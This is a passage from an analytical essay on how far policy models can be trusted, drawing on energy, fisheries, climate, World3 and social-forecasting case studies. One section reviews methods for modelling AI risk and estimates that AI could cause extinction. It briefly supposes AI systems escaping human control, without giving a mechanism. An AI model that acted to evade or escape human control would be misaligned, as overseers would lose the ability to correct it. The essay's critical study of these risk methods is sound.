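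In a 2020 manifesto in *Nature*, the statistician Andrea Saltelli and colleagues warned that a model's results partly reflect the interests, biases and disciplines of the people who built it. Policymakers may not want to look closely at a model. Edmonds and Gershenson suggest in *Modelling Complexity for Policy* that policymakers tolerate a model's mathematics, which makes the model hard for them to understand, because it provides the backing of "science".

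### Energy for a finite world

The best-known example is *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), a seven-year study of the world's energy supply by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. It projected supply for the next half-century, and its two main scenarios relied on a large expansion of nuclear power, including fast-breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. Linked computer models generated the figures, and the study claimed to give politicians an objective, factual analysis.

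Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, tested that claim by ignoring the models' inner workings and comparing their inputs with their outputs. For example, he worked out a miniature oil projection, or "scenariette", directly from the input data and compared it with the full one. He found that the modellers had effectively prescribed several of the main results in the inputs, and that these results passed through the models unchanged.

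Suppose, for example, that a model must find the cheapest way to supply 100 units of energy, and the modeller limits the amount of each fuel.

| Fuel | Cost per unit | Modeller's limit | Model's choice | Choice if nuclear costs 5% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Gas | 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Nuclear | 6.8 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Coal | 7 | None | 10 | 50 |

The first three choices are just the limits the modeller set, and coal fills the gap, so anyone could have worked out this result by hand. The last column illustrates a different weakness. The IIASA study had called its results robust, but a sensitivity analysis in *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984) found that small changes to the inputs could produce a very different energy supply.

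This doesn't prove the inputs were wrong. Every model's output follows from its inputs, and an informed guess about how fast countries can build reactors is a reasonable input. But people were arguing fiercely about nuclear power at the time, and a guess that came out of a computer looked like a finding. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, argued in a companion article that the models served partly as a symbol of scientific rigour, which gave the study's conclusions more authority than its analysis could support.

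IIASA's defenders replied, fairly, that the numbers were only one layer of the study and that its scenarios were not predictions. But *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992* (Schrattenholzer, 1992) describes the two scenarios as the most visible part of the report. The institute had also stated that its energy programme left out politics, institutions and most social questions. Readers who wondered whether the public would accept breeder reactors therefore had a warning, but no figure to compare with the scenarios' detailed tables.

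### Who gets to know how many fish there are?

On 2 July 1992, Canada's fisheries minister banned cod fishing off the northeast coast of Newfoundland and Labrador, and 30,000 people lost their jobs that day. Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019), in *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy*, use the collapse of the cod stock as a warning to modellers. Through much of the 1980s, official models showed the stock growing, and companies kept investing. Inshore fishermen repeatedly objected that the fish were disappearing. Commissions investigated their concerns but drew support from the model-based figures and missed the decline. In 1989 the fisheries department revised its models and found that it had overestimated the stock by up to a factor of two.

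An error of that size can ruin a fishery quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stock grows by a quarter each year and managers then set a quota of a fifth of the fish, which would keep the stock steady. If they think there are twice as many fish as there are, the quota takes two-fifths. The stock then shrinks by a quarter every year, and less than a quarter is left after five years.

A later inquiry, the Harris panel, concluded that the scientists had been "lulled by false data signals" and were too confident in their predictions. Edmonds and ní Aodha also cite the researcher Finlayson, who argued that scientists and officials had become so committed to the idea of a strong recovery that they read it into the models.

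The models weren't the only cause. Other accounts of the collapse blame overfishing, environmental conditions and bad management, and a revised model revealed the size of the error. Officials also couldn't simply have trusted the people on the water, because trawler companies were still making good catches offshore. But the inshore fishermen were right, and the official method had no way to include their evidence. Edmonds and ní Aodha call this narrowing the evidential base. They add that people tend to trust a model more the further they are from those who built it.

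If a profession were losing its skills, clients might be in the position of the inshore fishermen, or junior staff who notice that nobody can explain the software's answers. Their complaints would look like anecdotes next to a chart of rising productivity.

### The price of a tonne of carbon

Economists use integrated assessment models, which link the economy to the climate, to estimate the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck called these models close to useless for policy. He objected that modellers can choose two crucial inputs more or less as they like.

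The discount rate sets how much less future damage counts than damage today. A trillion dollars of damage in 100 years counts as about $370 billion today at a rate of 1% a year, but only $20 billion at 4%. The damage function gives the share of the world's output lost at each level of warming. Pindyck thought economists had neither the theory nor the data to know its shape at high temperatures.

Another economist, Martin Weitzman, had already shown how much that shape matters. In one standard version, warming of T degrees Celsius destroys this share of output:

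1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)²)

Weitzman added a term, (T/6.081)^6.754, to the sum in the denominator. At 2 degrees the two versions give nearly the same loss, about 1%. At 6 degrees the original gives 8% and Weitzman's 50%. Nobody has seen an economy under 6 degrees of warming, so we have no data to show which is more accurate.

Defenders of the models, including the economists Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, replied that governments need some figure. If regulators leave climate damage out of a cost-benefit analysis because its value is uncertain, they in effect set the value at zero. A US appeals court rejected that practice in a 2007 case about fuel economy, because the value, though uncertain, was certainly not zero. John Weyant, who has organised comparisons of such models for decades, added that the models are most useful for understanding how policies interact.

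The court's point is good, and it applies to any harm that a model omits. But a committee could choose the figure and explain why, so it doesn't have to come from a model. Pindyck wanted to ask experts how likely a catastrophe was and how much it would cost to avoid. That would be simpler, but the experts would still need some basis for their estimates.

### What do AI risk models cover?

Quantitative modelling of AI risk is new, and so far it mainly covers harms that modellers can describe as a sequence of events. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps. They choose scenarios, break each one into parts, and estimate the risk without AI. Then they pick indicators, such as scores on hacking tests, and ask experts how much an AI with a given score would change each part. Finally, a simulation combines the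 estimates. For a cyber attack, the expected damage in a year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage. Suppose that 200 criminal groups each try five times a year, that the chances of completing the three stages are 50%, 40% and 10%, and that each successful attack does $1 million of damage. The groups would succeed 20 times a year and do $20 million of damage. If AI raises the chance of completing the last stage to 30%, the damage triples, so that stage is a good place to put defences.

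Murray and colleagues designed the method for cyber attacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though they have tested it mostly on cyber attacks. They don't claim that it applies to "more diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time", such as disruption of the labour market, and don't explain further. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which covers cyber attacks, the same kinds of weapon and part of loss of control. In a footnote, they exclude labour displacement and algorithmic bias without giving a reason, though they accept that some of the same questions may arise there.

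The methods may explain this. A cyber attack can be counted because it has an attacker, a beginning and a moment of success. AccComp had no attack to count, and the accountants' reliance on their software was both a cause and an effect of their lost skill. The formula above can't represent that feedback loop. Both groups also favour Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a standard network can't directly represent a feedback loop either.

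A model of cyber attacks can reasonably leave out structural harms, but it is dangerous to add up the modelled risks and treat the sum as the total. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Suppose a government tolerates $100 million of expected damage a year from an AI system, and the modelled risks come to $60 million. The system passes, but that is the right decision only if the expected damage from everything outside the models is less than $40 million, and nobody has estimated that damage.

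The expert estimates can also seem more reliable than they are. Few people understand both AI and a field such as hacking, and a single model can take them up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds. They checked the method against two groups of human experts, and its trends and reasoning were close to those of one group. But the five simulated experts may share the language model's mistakes, and Jackson and colleagues think it is circular to use AI to estimate the risks of AI. Someone who read only a summary citing "five expert estimates" would not know about either problem.

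### What does the EU ask companies to model?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide that makers of the most advanced models can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, modelling the risk with methods that are at least "state of the art", and estimating the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

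The glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines risk modelling as a structured way of specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. A causal map could meet that definition, but it is unclear whether it would count as state of the art, since Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what the state of the art is.

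The Code can cover structural harms. When companies list possible risks, they must draw on examples that include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power. But the only risks that every company must treat as systemic are the four that Murray and colleagues designed their method for. Each company decides whether any other risk is systemic and stems from its own model.

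That test works better for a cyber attack than for the loss of a skill. If ten companies' models each did a tenth of a profession's routine work, each company could truthfully report that withdrawing its model would change little, because users would switch to one of the other nine. The profession could still lose its skills through the combined effect of all ten models.

The Code lists interviews with lay people and community consultations among the ways to gather information. People like the inshore fishermen could contribute through these, but a company may choose other methods from the list.

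### A number for extinction

Some of the most quoted numbers in AI policy come from no detailed model at all. They are estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a number and reject all of them:

- Past cases. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened.
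- Theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, because they have counted small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.
- Personal judgement. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. The gap between the high end of the experts and the low end of the superforecasters was at least a hundredfold.

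A good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

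They also object on political grounds. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a guess doesn't provide any. They complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. When Lina Khan headed the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.

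Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI's economic effects and of its progress on well-defined tasks. So their argument is strong against estimates of the probability that humans will permanently lose control of their civilisation, which could happen only once. It is weaker against forecasts of lost skill, because many professions could lose skills one after another, and the early cases would provide a record for judging the later ones.

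Murray and colleagues defend quantification on the grounds that a forecast of ten times more damage can turn out to be wrong, whereas a forecast of "significantly" more is hard to refute. Numbers also allow comparisons with other industries, such as US aviation, where rules require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that numbers help to show which step of a scenario needs attention and how uncertain an estimate is. They also warn of "quantitative bias", the habit of giving too much weight to numbers merely because they are numbers. The benefits of numbers are good reasons to quantify the risk of cyber attacks, which happen every year and can prove an estimate wrong, but they give little support to an estimate of extinction risk.

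A harder point to answer is that a decision can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose that a restriction on AI would cause a loss of 1 unit and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100. If we compare only expected losses, rejecting the restriction makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. The experts' median of 3% would justify the restriction and the superforecasters' 0.38% would not, so the decision would depend on which group's estimate policymakers used.

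Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid that choice by favouring policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But they also hold that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. As one reader of their essay objected, uncertainty should count against that claim too.

### Is judgement without a model any better?

Defenders of modelling can also reply that expert judgement made without a model has its own authority and is harder to inspect. If IIASA had instead asked a dozen eminent physicists, and they had recommended breeder reactors, Keepin would have had no inputs to compare with the outputs. Because IIASA used a model, he could show where the result came from. IIASA itself published his first critique. In Canada, the department could discover that its estimate was wrong by a factor of two because it had written the estimate down.

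But this kind of inspection takes training, access and time. A fisherman can ask a biologist why she thinks the cod are recovering, and judge her answer. He can't do that with several hundred lines of code, so a model may be easier for specialists to check but harder for everyone else. Inspection may also come too late. Keepin's first critique appeared two years after the energy study, and Canada banned cod fishing three years after it corrected its figures.

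Saltelli and colleagues have proposed a more systematic remedy called sensitivity auditing. Unlike an ordinary sensitivity analysis, it also examines how people use the model and whom it serves. The auditor looks for unstated assumptions and checks whether anyone has exaggerated or understated uncertainty to suit a conclusion, and whether the model addresses the right question.

An auditor of the cyber models might first check the assumption that the stages of an attack are independent. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at evading detection too. As with Kulveit's ten assumptions, the error can be large. If AI is equally likely to give attackers a 90% chance at all three stages of an attack or a 10% chance at all three, the whole attack has a 36.5% chance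 of success, nearly three times the 12.5% that a model with independent stages would give.

An audit would also be useful for Park and colleagues' threshold of 0.85, which depends on people's initial skill. The auditor would ask who might want to quote the threshold. A company whose AI scored 0.80 could advertise it as safely below 0.85, even though a less skilled profession could tip at 0.80.

Auditing works less well for finding what a model leaves out. An auditor with the same training as the modellers could vary every number in Park and colleagues' equations and never notice that the people being modelled don't react to losing a skill. Accountants or clients might notice, so it would help to let them add questions to the audit. The auditors must also be independent. Participants in the AI risk workshop argued that no organisation should help to build a model and then audit it, but they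 also worried that the field has too few resources to keep up with new risks. Any model that passes an audit gains authority, even if the auditor missed its main fault.

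## How well have earlier models of society done?

An audit can miss a model's main fault, but later events may expose it. The best-known test case is World3, a model of the whole world that a team at MIT built around 1970 for the Club of Rome, an informal group concerned with global problems. The team's book about it, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), sold 10 million copies and warned that economic growth could end in collapse. Since then, other researchers have tested more directly how predictable social outcomes are, by running the same market several times or giving many teams the same forecasting task.

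### Inside World3

World3 is a system dynamics model with five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. Brian Hayes, who rebuilt it line by line for *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), counted about 150 equations. Of these, 12 track stocks and 21 set the flows that fill and drain them. The rest carry influences between parts of the model, such as the effect of health services on the death rate. The model also needs more than 400 constants and starting values.

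Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce the output that pays for further factories. In the standard run, which continues historical habits, resources become scarce and industry has to put more of its capital into extracting them. That leaves less for food, services and new factories, and the population eventually falls. Doubling the resources leads to a collapse caused by pollution instead. Only one of the book's 12 scenarios avoids a decline, and in that one people choose to have smaller families and to limit industrial output.

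The modellers said that these scenarios were not predictions. But *Beyond the Limits*, a 1992 sequel by Meadows, Meadows and Randers, restated the original conclusion as a conditional forecast. If growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the "most probable result" would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industry. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* points out that the turning points in all the original book's graphs come after 2000, although some critics claimed the book had predicted that resources would run out by 1990.

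### What the critics said

The economist William Nordhaus reviewed World3's forerunner in 1973 and called it "measurement without data". In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) described the movement inspired by *The Limits to Growth* as the latest peak in a cycle of pessimism that began with Thomas Malthus in the early 1800s. That history is a reason to treat such warnings with caution, but earlier pessimists' mistakes don't show that the book's warning was wrong.

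*Models of Doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex, criticised World3's assumptions and loose statistics, and argued that technical and social progress could overcome natural limits or keep postponing them. The economist Robert Solow argued that if a scarce resource's price rose, firms would use less of it, like the users of tin in Hayek's example, and would also look for substitutes. World3 left out this balancing loop, much as Park and colleagues left out people's reaction to losing a skill.

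Herrington replies that prices often fail to reflect the damage. She cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, many of them indirect, amount to 6.4% of world output. She also notes that even the scenarios with very fast technological progress end in decline. So Solow's loop exists but may be weak, and neither side could show by argument how strong it is.

On the day of the book's launch, two economists from Resources for the Future, an American research institute, wrote in the Washington Post that the results were very sensitive to uncertain assumptions. Graham Turner later reran the model with parameter changes that other critics had proposed, and the collapse still occurred, though at a different time. This answers a complaint about the model's numbers, but changing the numbers can't show whether the equations have the right form. For example, Hayes found that World3 multiplies the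 effects of health services, food, pollution and crowding on life expectancy. With multiplication, a total loss of health services would push life expectancy to zero, so the modellers added a rule that keeps it between 20 and 80 years. If they had added the effects instead, losing health services would have removed only one contribution to life expectancy.

### Why a good fit proved so little

Turner compared World3 with real data in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time the standard run fitted best. Herrington repeated the comparison in 2020 using a later version of the model, ten variables and four scenarios. The table shows the gap between each scenario and the most recent data for three of those variables. A minus sign means the scenario was too low. The last column counts how often each scenario came closest across all ten variables, including ties.

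| Scenario | What happens later | Population | Food per person | Welfare | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run out | −6% | −15% | −4% | 4 |
| Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | −5% | −14% | −2% | 6 |
| Very fast technological progress | Decline without collapse | −5% | −12% | −1% | 7 |
| Stabilised world | Lasting stability | −11% | −10% | −1% | 3 |

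The four scenarios lead to very different futures, but they fit the past about equally well because many of their curves barely diverge before 2020. Herrington warns that another year of data could change which scenario fits best.

Evidence supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when the theory is false. Suppose someone gives a collapse scenario a 20% chance, and steady growth up to 2020 had a 90% chance if the scenario is right and an 85% chance if it is wrong. That growth should raise their confidence only to 21%. A sharp fall in world output near the predicted date would be much stronger evidence. If it had a 50% chance under the scenario and a 2% chance otherwise, their confidence should rise from 20% to 86%.

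Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, tried to improve the fit by using a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters. The overall error fell by 18%, and the adjusted model shows a collapse between 2024 and 2030 as resources run out. But the fit improved for only five of the eight data series, and got worse for food, resources and welfare. Some of the new parameter values are also hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110, and labour force participation came out at 102%. Participation can't exceed 100%, so something else in the model is probably wrong.

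Nebel and colleagues also found that the data fit a collapse from resource depletion slightly better than one from pollution, whereas Herrington found the reverse. The two causes would require different policies. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, had already noted that some of World3's main quantities, such as non-renewable resources, are hard to check against available data. Neither Herrington nor Nebel and colleagues compared World3 with a simple trend line, so their results don't show that its 150 equations fit the data any better.

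According to Nebel and colleagues, the model's relationships are "only valid for the rising edge" of the curves, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. They also warn against relying on the timing of the peak. When they wrote, industrial growth had slowed but not turned into decline. A later commentary, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, compared the adjusted model's industrial curve with world motor vehicle production and did not find the slump the model predicted. Data from one industry can't refute a model of all industry, but data from after a predicted peak are a much better test than another match with the years before it.

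Reproducing a collapse may not make a model any better supported. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of Easter Island with two variables, population and resources. Its designers wanted to explain why the island's population had crashed in the 1600s, and the model did produce a crash, but researchers have since shown that the real population never crashed then.

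### One market, eight histories

Real societies have only one history, so nobody can check how differently events might have turned out. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by building a small online market, known as the Music Lab, and running it many times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

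Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random among eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how many times earlier members of their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. In one version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a random arrangement. In another, the most downloaded songs were at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

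The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads across all pairs of worlds. For example, if a song had 1% of downloads in one world, 3% in another and 8% in a third, the differences would be 2, 5 and 7 percentage points, which average 4.7.

When people could see each other's choices, the hits were bigger and harder to predict. Both effects were stronger when the songs were listed in order of popularity. Songs that people liked when choosing alone rarely did badly, and songs they disliked rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. More information about the songs or the listeners would not have made the hits predictable, because the eight worlds had the same songs and similar listeners.

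A model of this market could therefore represent the mechanism correctly and still be unable to predict the winner. It could, however, predict that stronger social influence leads to greater inequality, which is the kind of pattern Hayek had in mind. Firms also watch each other when deciding whether to hand work to AI, so small early differences might determine which professions lose their skills first.

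The comparison could understate or overstate how much social influence matters among firms. Salganik, Dodds and Watts expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics add to it. But a firm that copies its rivals also finds out whether the software works, and that experience could make different histories more alike. In AccComp's case, that experience would have made matters worse, because the software worked very well. A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), used falsified download counts, which made a song's popularity depend less on its appeal and led people to download fewer songs overall.

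### 160 teams and 4,242 families

Individual lives may be easier to predict than hit songs, given enough information. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested this with a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a long-running study of American families with a child born around 2000. They covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, from interviews, home visits and psychological tests between the child's birth and age nine.

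The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They received the answers for half of the families and predicted the rest. The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

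A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for every family scores 0. The best of the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means it was 2.5% smaller.

The organisers also built a simple benchmark from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. It did almost as well as the best teams and beat many of the others. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, so combining them hardly helped. All the teams tended to miss the unusual cases, such as evicted families, which a social worker would most want to find.

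More than 750 journal articles had used these data, so Salganik and colleagues ask what researchers really understood. One answer is that they understood little. Another is that a person can understand causes without being able to predict individual cases, and a calculation supports this. Suppose half of a large group of families receive help that cuts their risk of eviction from 6% to 3%. That effect would matter a great deal to anyone choosing a policy. Yet knowing which families received the help would give an R² of only about 0.005, because most families in both halves are never evicted. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model ranks policies well or badly. Finding out would take an experiment on the policies themselves.

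### Forecasting a whole country

Much of the luck averages out when many cases are added up. If 1,000 families each have an independent 6% risk of eviction, between about 45 and 75 of them will be evicted 95% of the time, even though nobody can say which ones. But if the risk is 3% in a good year and 9% in a bad one, the total will be close to 30 or close to 90, and more information about the families won't help a forecaster who doesn't know which kind of year is coming.

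*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested forecasts of totals and averages in a very unusual year. In May 2020, early in the pandemic, 86 teams of scientists forecast up to 12 measures of American society for each of the next 12 months. The measures included life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias. In November, 120 teams made forecasts for the remaining six months, and teams from the first round could revise their earlier forecasts.

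The organisers compared the teams with three simple methods: the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, in which each month starts from the last one and changes by a random amount. The scientists did significantly better than all three on only one of 12 measures in May and five in November. A straight line was about twice as accurate as the scientists' November forecasts of polarisation. The organisers asked 802 members of the public for forecasts in May, and the scientists did better than the public on four of the 12 measures, including life satisfaction.

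Teams still did a little better if their members had published research on the topic or had entered forecasting contests before. Forecasts based on past data were more accurate than those based on theory or intuition alone, and simpler statistical models did better than complex ones. The teams' confidence did not predict their accuracy.

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look, but the May forecasts were worse for the first six months than for the last six. Many teams had assumed that the next few months would resemble the last few. The pandemic moved several measures away from their recent levels, and they later drifted back. New information helped more than a shorter wait did. For the same six months, teams that took part in both rounds had an average error of 2.54 with their May forecasts and 1.99 with their November ones, about a fifth less. (An error of 1 equals the average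 miss, before the pandemic, from assuming that each month would be the same as the last.)

### From songs and families to AI

The benchmarks are easy to apply to AI's structural harms. A model meant to identify which accountants could no longer work without their software should be more accurate than a guess based on a few obvious facts, such as their last unaided test score and how recently they did the job by hand. A model of a whole profession should at least be more accurate than a straight-line projection of the past trend.

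Researchers could also use the design of the Fragile Families Challenge to test language models on outcomes that can't be in their training data. Salganik and colleagues ran the contest after interviewers had collected the answers but before anyone outside the study could see them. Long-running surveys regularly have a gap like this between collecting data and releasing it. Researchers could collect a language model's predictions during that gap and compare them with those of a four-variable benchmark.

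It is less clear how much individual unpredictability matters for these harms. Forecasting gradual disempowerment doesn't require knowing what will happen to any particular worker, because the luck of individual workers would mostly average out. But the effects of a sudden improvement in AI wouldn't average out, because it would affect millions of people at once, like a bad year for all 1,000 families. Imitation also stops luck from averaging out, as the Music Lab found, and a civilisation is more like one of its eight worlds than their average.

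The success of simple methods can also be misleading, because a straight line often does well while conditions are stable but can never forecast a turning point. In an invented example, two models forecast a profession's skill over 30 years. A trend line is wrong by 1 point in each of 29 quiet years and by 50 points in the year that skill collapses. A tipping model is wrong by 3 points in each quiet year and by 10 in the collapse. The trend line has the lower average error, 2.6 against 3.2, although it misses the only event that matters. If the errors are squared, so that large ones count for more, the tipping model has the lower average, 12 against 84. The Fragile Families Challenge squared its errors and the Forecasting Collaborative did not, so the choice of score could decide which kind of model looks better.

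The fact that trend lines can miss a collapse isn't enough reason to trust a tipping model. Until a collapse occurs, nobody knows whether the tipping model would be wrong by 10 points or by 100, and it might predict collapses that never come. A record of its forecasts for many professions could show how large its errors are and how often it raises false alarms, but only if some of those professions had already tipped.

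Relationships that held in the past may also break down. Resources for the Future observed that even the link between investment and growth varies enormously between countries and periods, and expected still more variation across great technological or institutional changes. A model fitted to an economy that needs human labour could fail if AI removed that need. The pandemic forecasts suggest that forecasting over short periods and starting again from new data could partly solve this problem. Researchers could predict a profession's skill six months ahead, test a sample of its members without AI, and revise the model. This could work for a harm that builds up over years, but not for one that becomes irreversible between tests.

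## How can a model that forecasts poorly still improve judgement?

Employers and regulators have to decide what to do about lost skill even if nobody can forecast it, and they will rely on some idea of how the harm works. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) argues that such an idea is already a model. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is using one, but its assumptions are hidden and nobody has worked out what they imply. When sceptics ask Epstein whether he can validate his models, he prefers to reply by asking whether they can validate their own implicit ones.

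Epstein lists 16 reasons other than prediction to build a model. One is explanation. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, although it can't predict when the next one will happen. Another is knowing what to look for. Physicists searched for radio waves because Maxwell's equations implied that they existed. A model can also put limits on plausible outcomes or show a policy's trade-offs.

Listing these aims doesn't show that models achieve them. Epstein's case also depends on how bad the unwritten models are, which researchers have tested.

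### How good are the models in people's heads?

In *Bathtub Dynamics* (Booth Sweeney and Sterman, 2000), students at an elite business school saw a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, and had to sketch how the amount of water in the tub changed. The patterns were simple, but fewer than half answered correctly. Performance did not vary systematically with age, nationality or earlier education, and later studies of other groups found similar results.

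Another version of the task uses a graph of people entering and leaving a department store. Of 85 school students in an algebra course, 80 could identify the minute when the most people entered, but only 8 could identify when the most people were inside. The students had already learned to build simple simulations in class.

People often mistakenly assume that a total rises and falls with its inflow, which could hide a structural harm. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts and 60 retire each year. It trains 100 new experts in the first year, but firms then give more of the beginners' work to AI, and the number trained falls by 10 each year.

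| Year | New experts | Retirements | Experts at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 1,090 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 1,100 |
| 7 | 40 | 60 | 1,070 |
| 9 | 20 | 60 | 1,000 |

After nine years the profession is as large as it was at the start, but it trains only a fifth as many people and is shrinking by 40 a year. Someone watching the total would have seen nothing wrong for the first five years. The arithmetic is simple once it is written down, and it doesn't require a forecast of how good AI will become.

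The bathtub experiments are good evidence that unaided judgement goes wrong even on easy problems. They are weaker evidence for modelling a society, because the students were given the flows, but someone modelling a society usually has to guess them.

### Why spraying can increase pests

A few equations can also reveal a feedback loop that people would otherwise miss. Suppose a farmer sprays a poison that kills both a pest and the insects that eat it. The farmer expects fewer pests. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, discusses a classic model that implies the opposite:

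V′ = rV − aVP

P′ = abVP − mP

Here V is the number of pests (the prey) and P the number of predators. The pests multiply at rate r, predators catch them at a rate set by a and turn them into offspring at a rate set by b, and predators die at rate m. Both populations go up and down in cycles, around these averages:

average pests = m/(ab)

average predators = r/a

Suppose the spray cuts the pests' growth rate, r, from 1 to 0.8 and raises the predators' death rate, m, from 0.5 to 0.7. The average number of predators falls by 20%, and the average number of pests rises by 40%. Pests increase because their average number depends on the predators' death rate and not on their own growth rate.

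But this model is false. It predicts that the cycles repeat forever, yet they don't if we add a limit on how many pests the land can feed. A farmer could reasonably ask why we should trust the result about spraying more than the result about cycles.

### When several false models agree

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Richard Levins (1966) wrote that a model that copied nature faithfully might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Modellers therefore have to simplify, and they can't be sure whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. Levins's answer was to study the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a central biological assumption. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on how any one of them simplifies.

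The result about spraying passes this test better than the cycles do. Weisberg reports that pests still gain relative to predators after spraying when the model includes a limit on the pests' food, and also when it includes a limit on how much each predator can eat.

Levins also gave an example of a result that fails. A standard equation for population growth implies that a species that multiplies faster will have a smaller average population, because it also crashes faster when conditions get worse. But suppose something else removes a constant share p of the population:

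x′ = rx(K − x)/K − px

Here x is the population and K is the largest population the environment can support. If conditions stay the same, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which increases with the growth rate r. With K at 100 and p at 0.1, a growth rate of 0.2 gives a population of 50, and a rate of 0.5 gives 80. Adding one term reverses the conclusion, so Levins refused to call the original result a biological fact.

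The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement between models isn't evidence about the world, because if every model in the set is false, they may all agree on something false. Levins replied that modellers use observation when they choose the central assumption and when they test the predictions. Weisberg adds that the method establishes only that if a certain structure is present, and nothing else interferes, a certain result will follow. This is a good answer to Orzack and Sober, but modellers still have to investigate whether the structure is present.

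Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they share the same mistakes. The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981) calls this illusory robustness in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. Three arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing will all fail together only 0.1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they rest on the same doubtful assumption. The rival models of lost skill agree about the value of practice, but they all assume that people learn by doing, so their agreement adds little evidence.

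### Mild preferences, separate neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is the best-known demonstration of what a simple model can and cannot show. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling asked what would happen if people were happy to live in mixed areas but did not want to be outnumbered by their neighbours.

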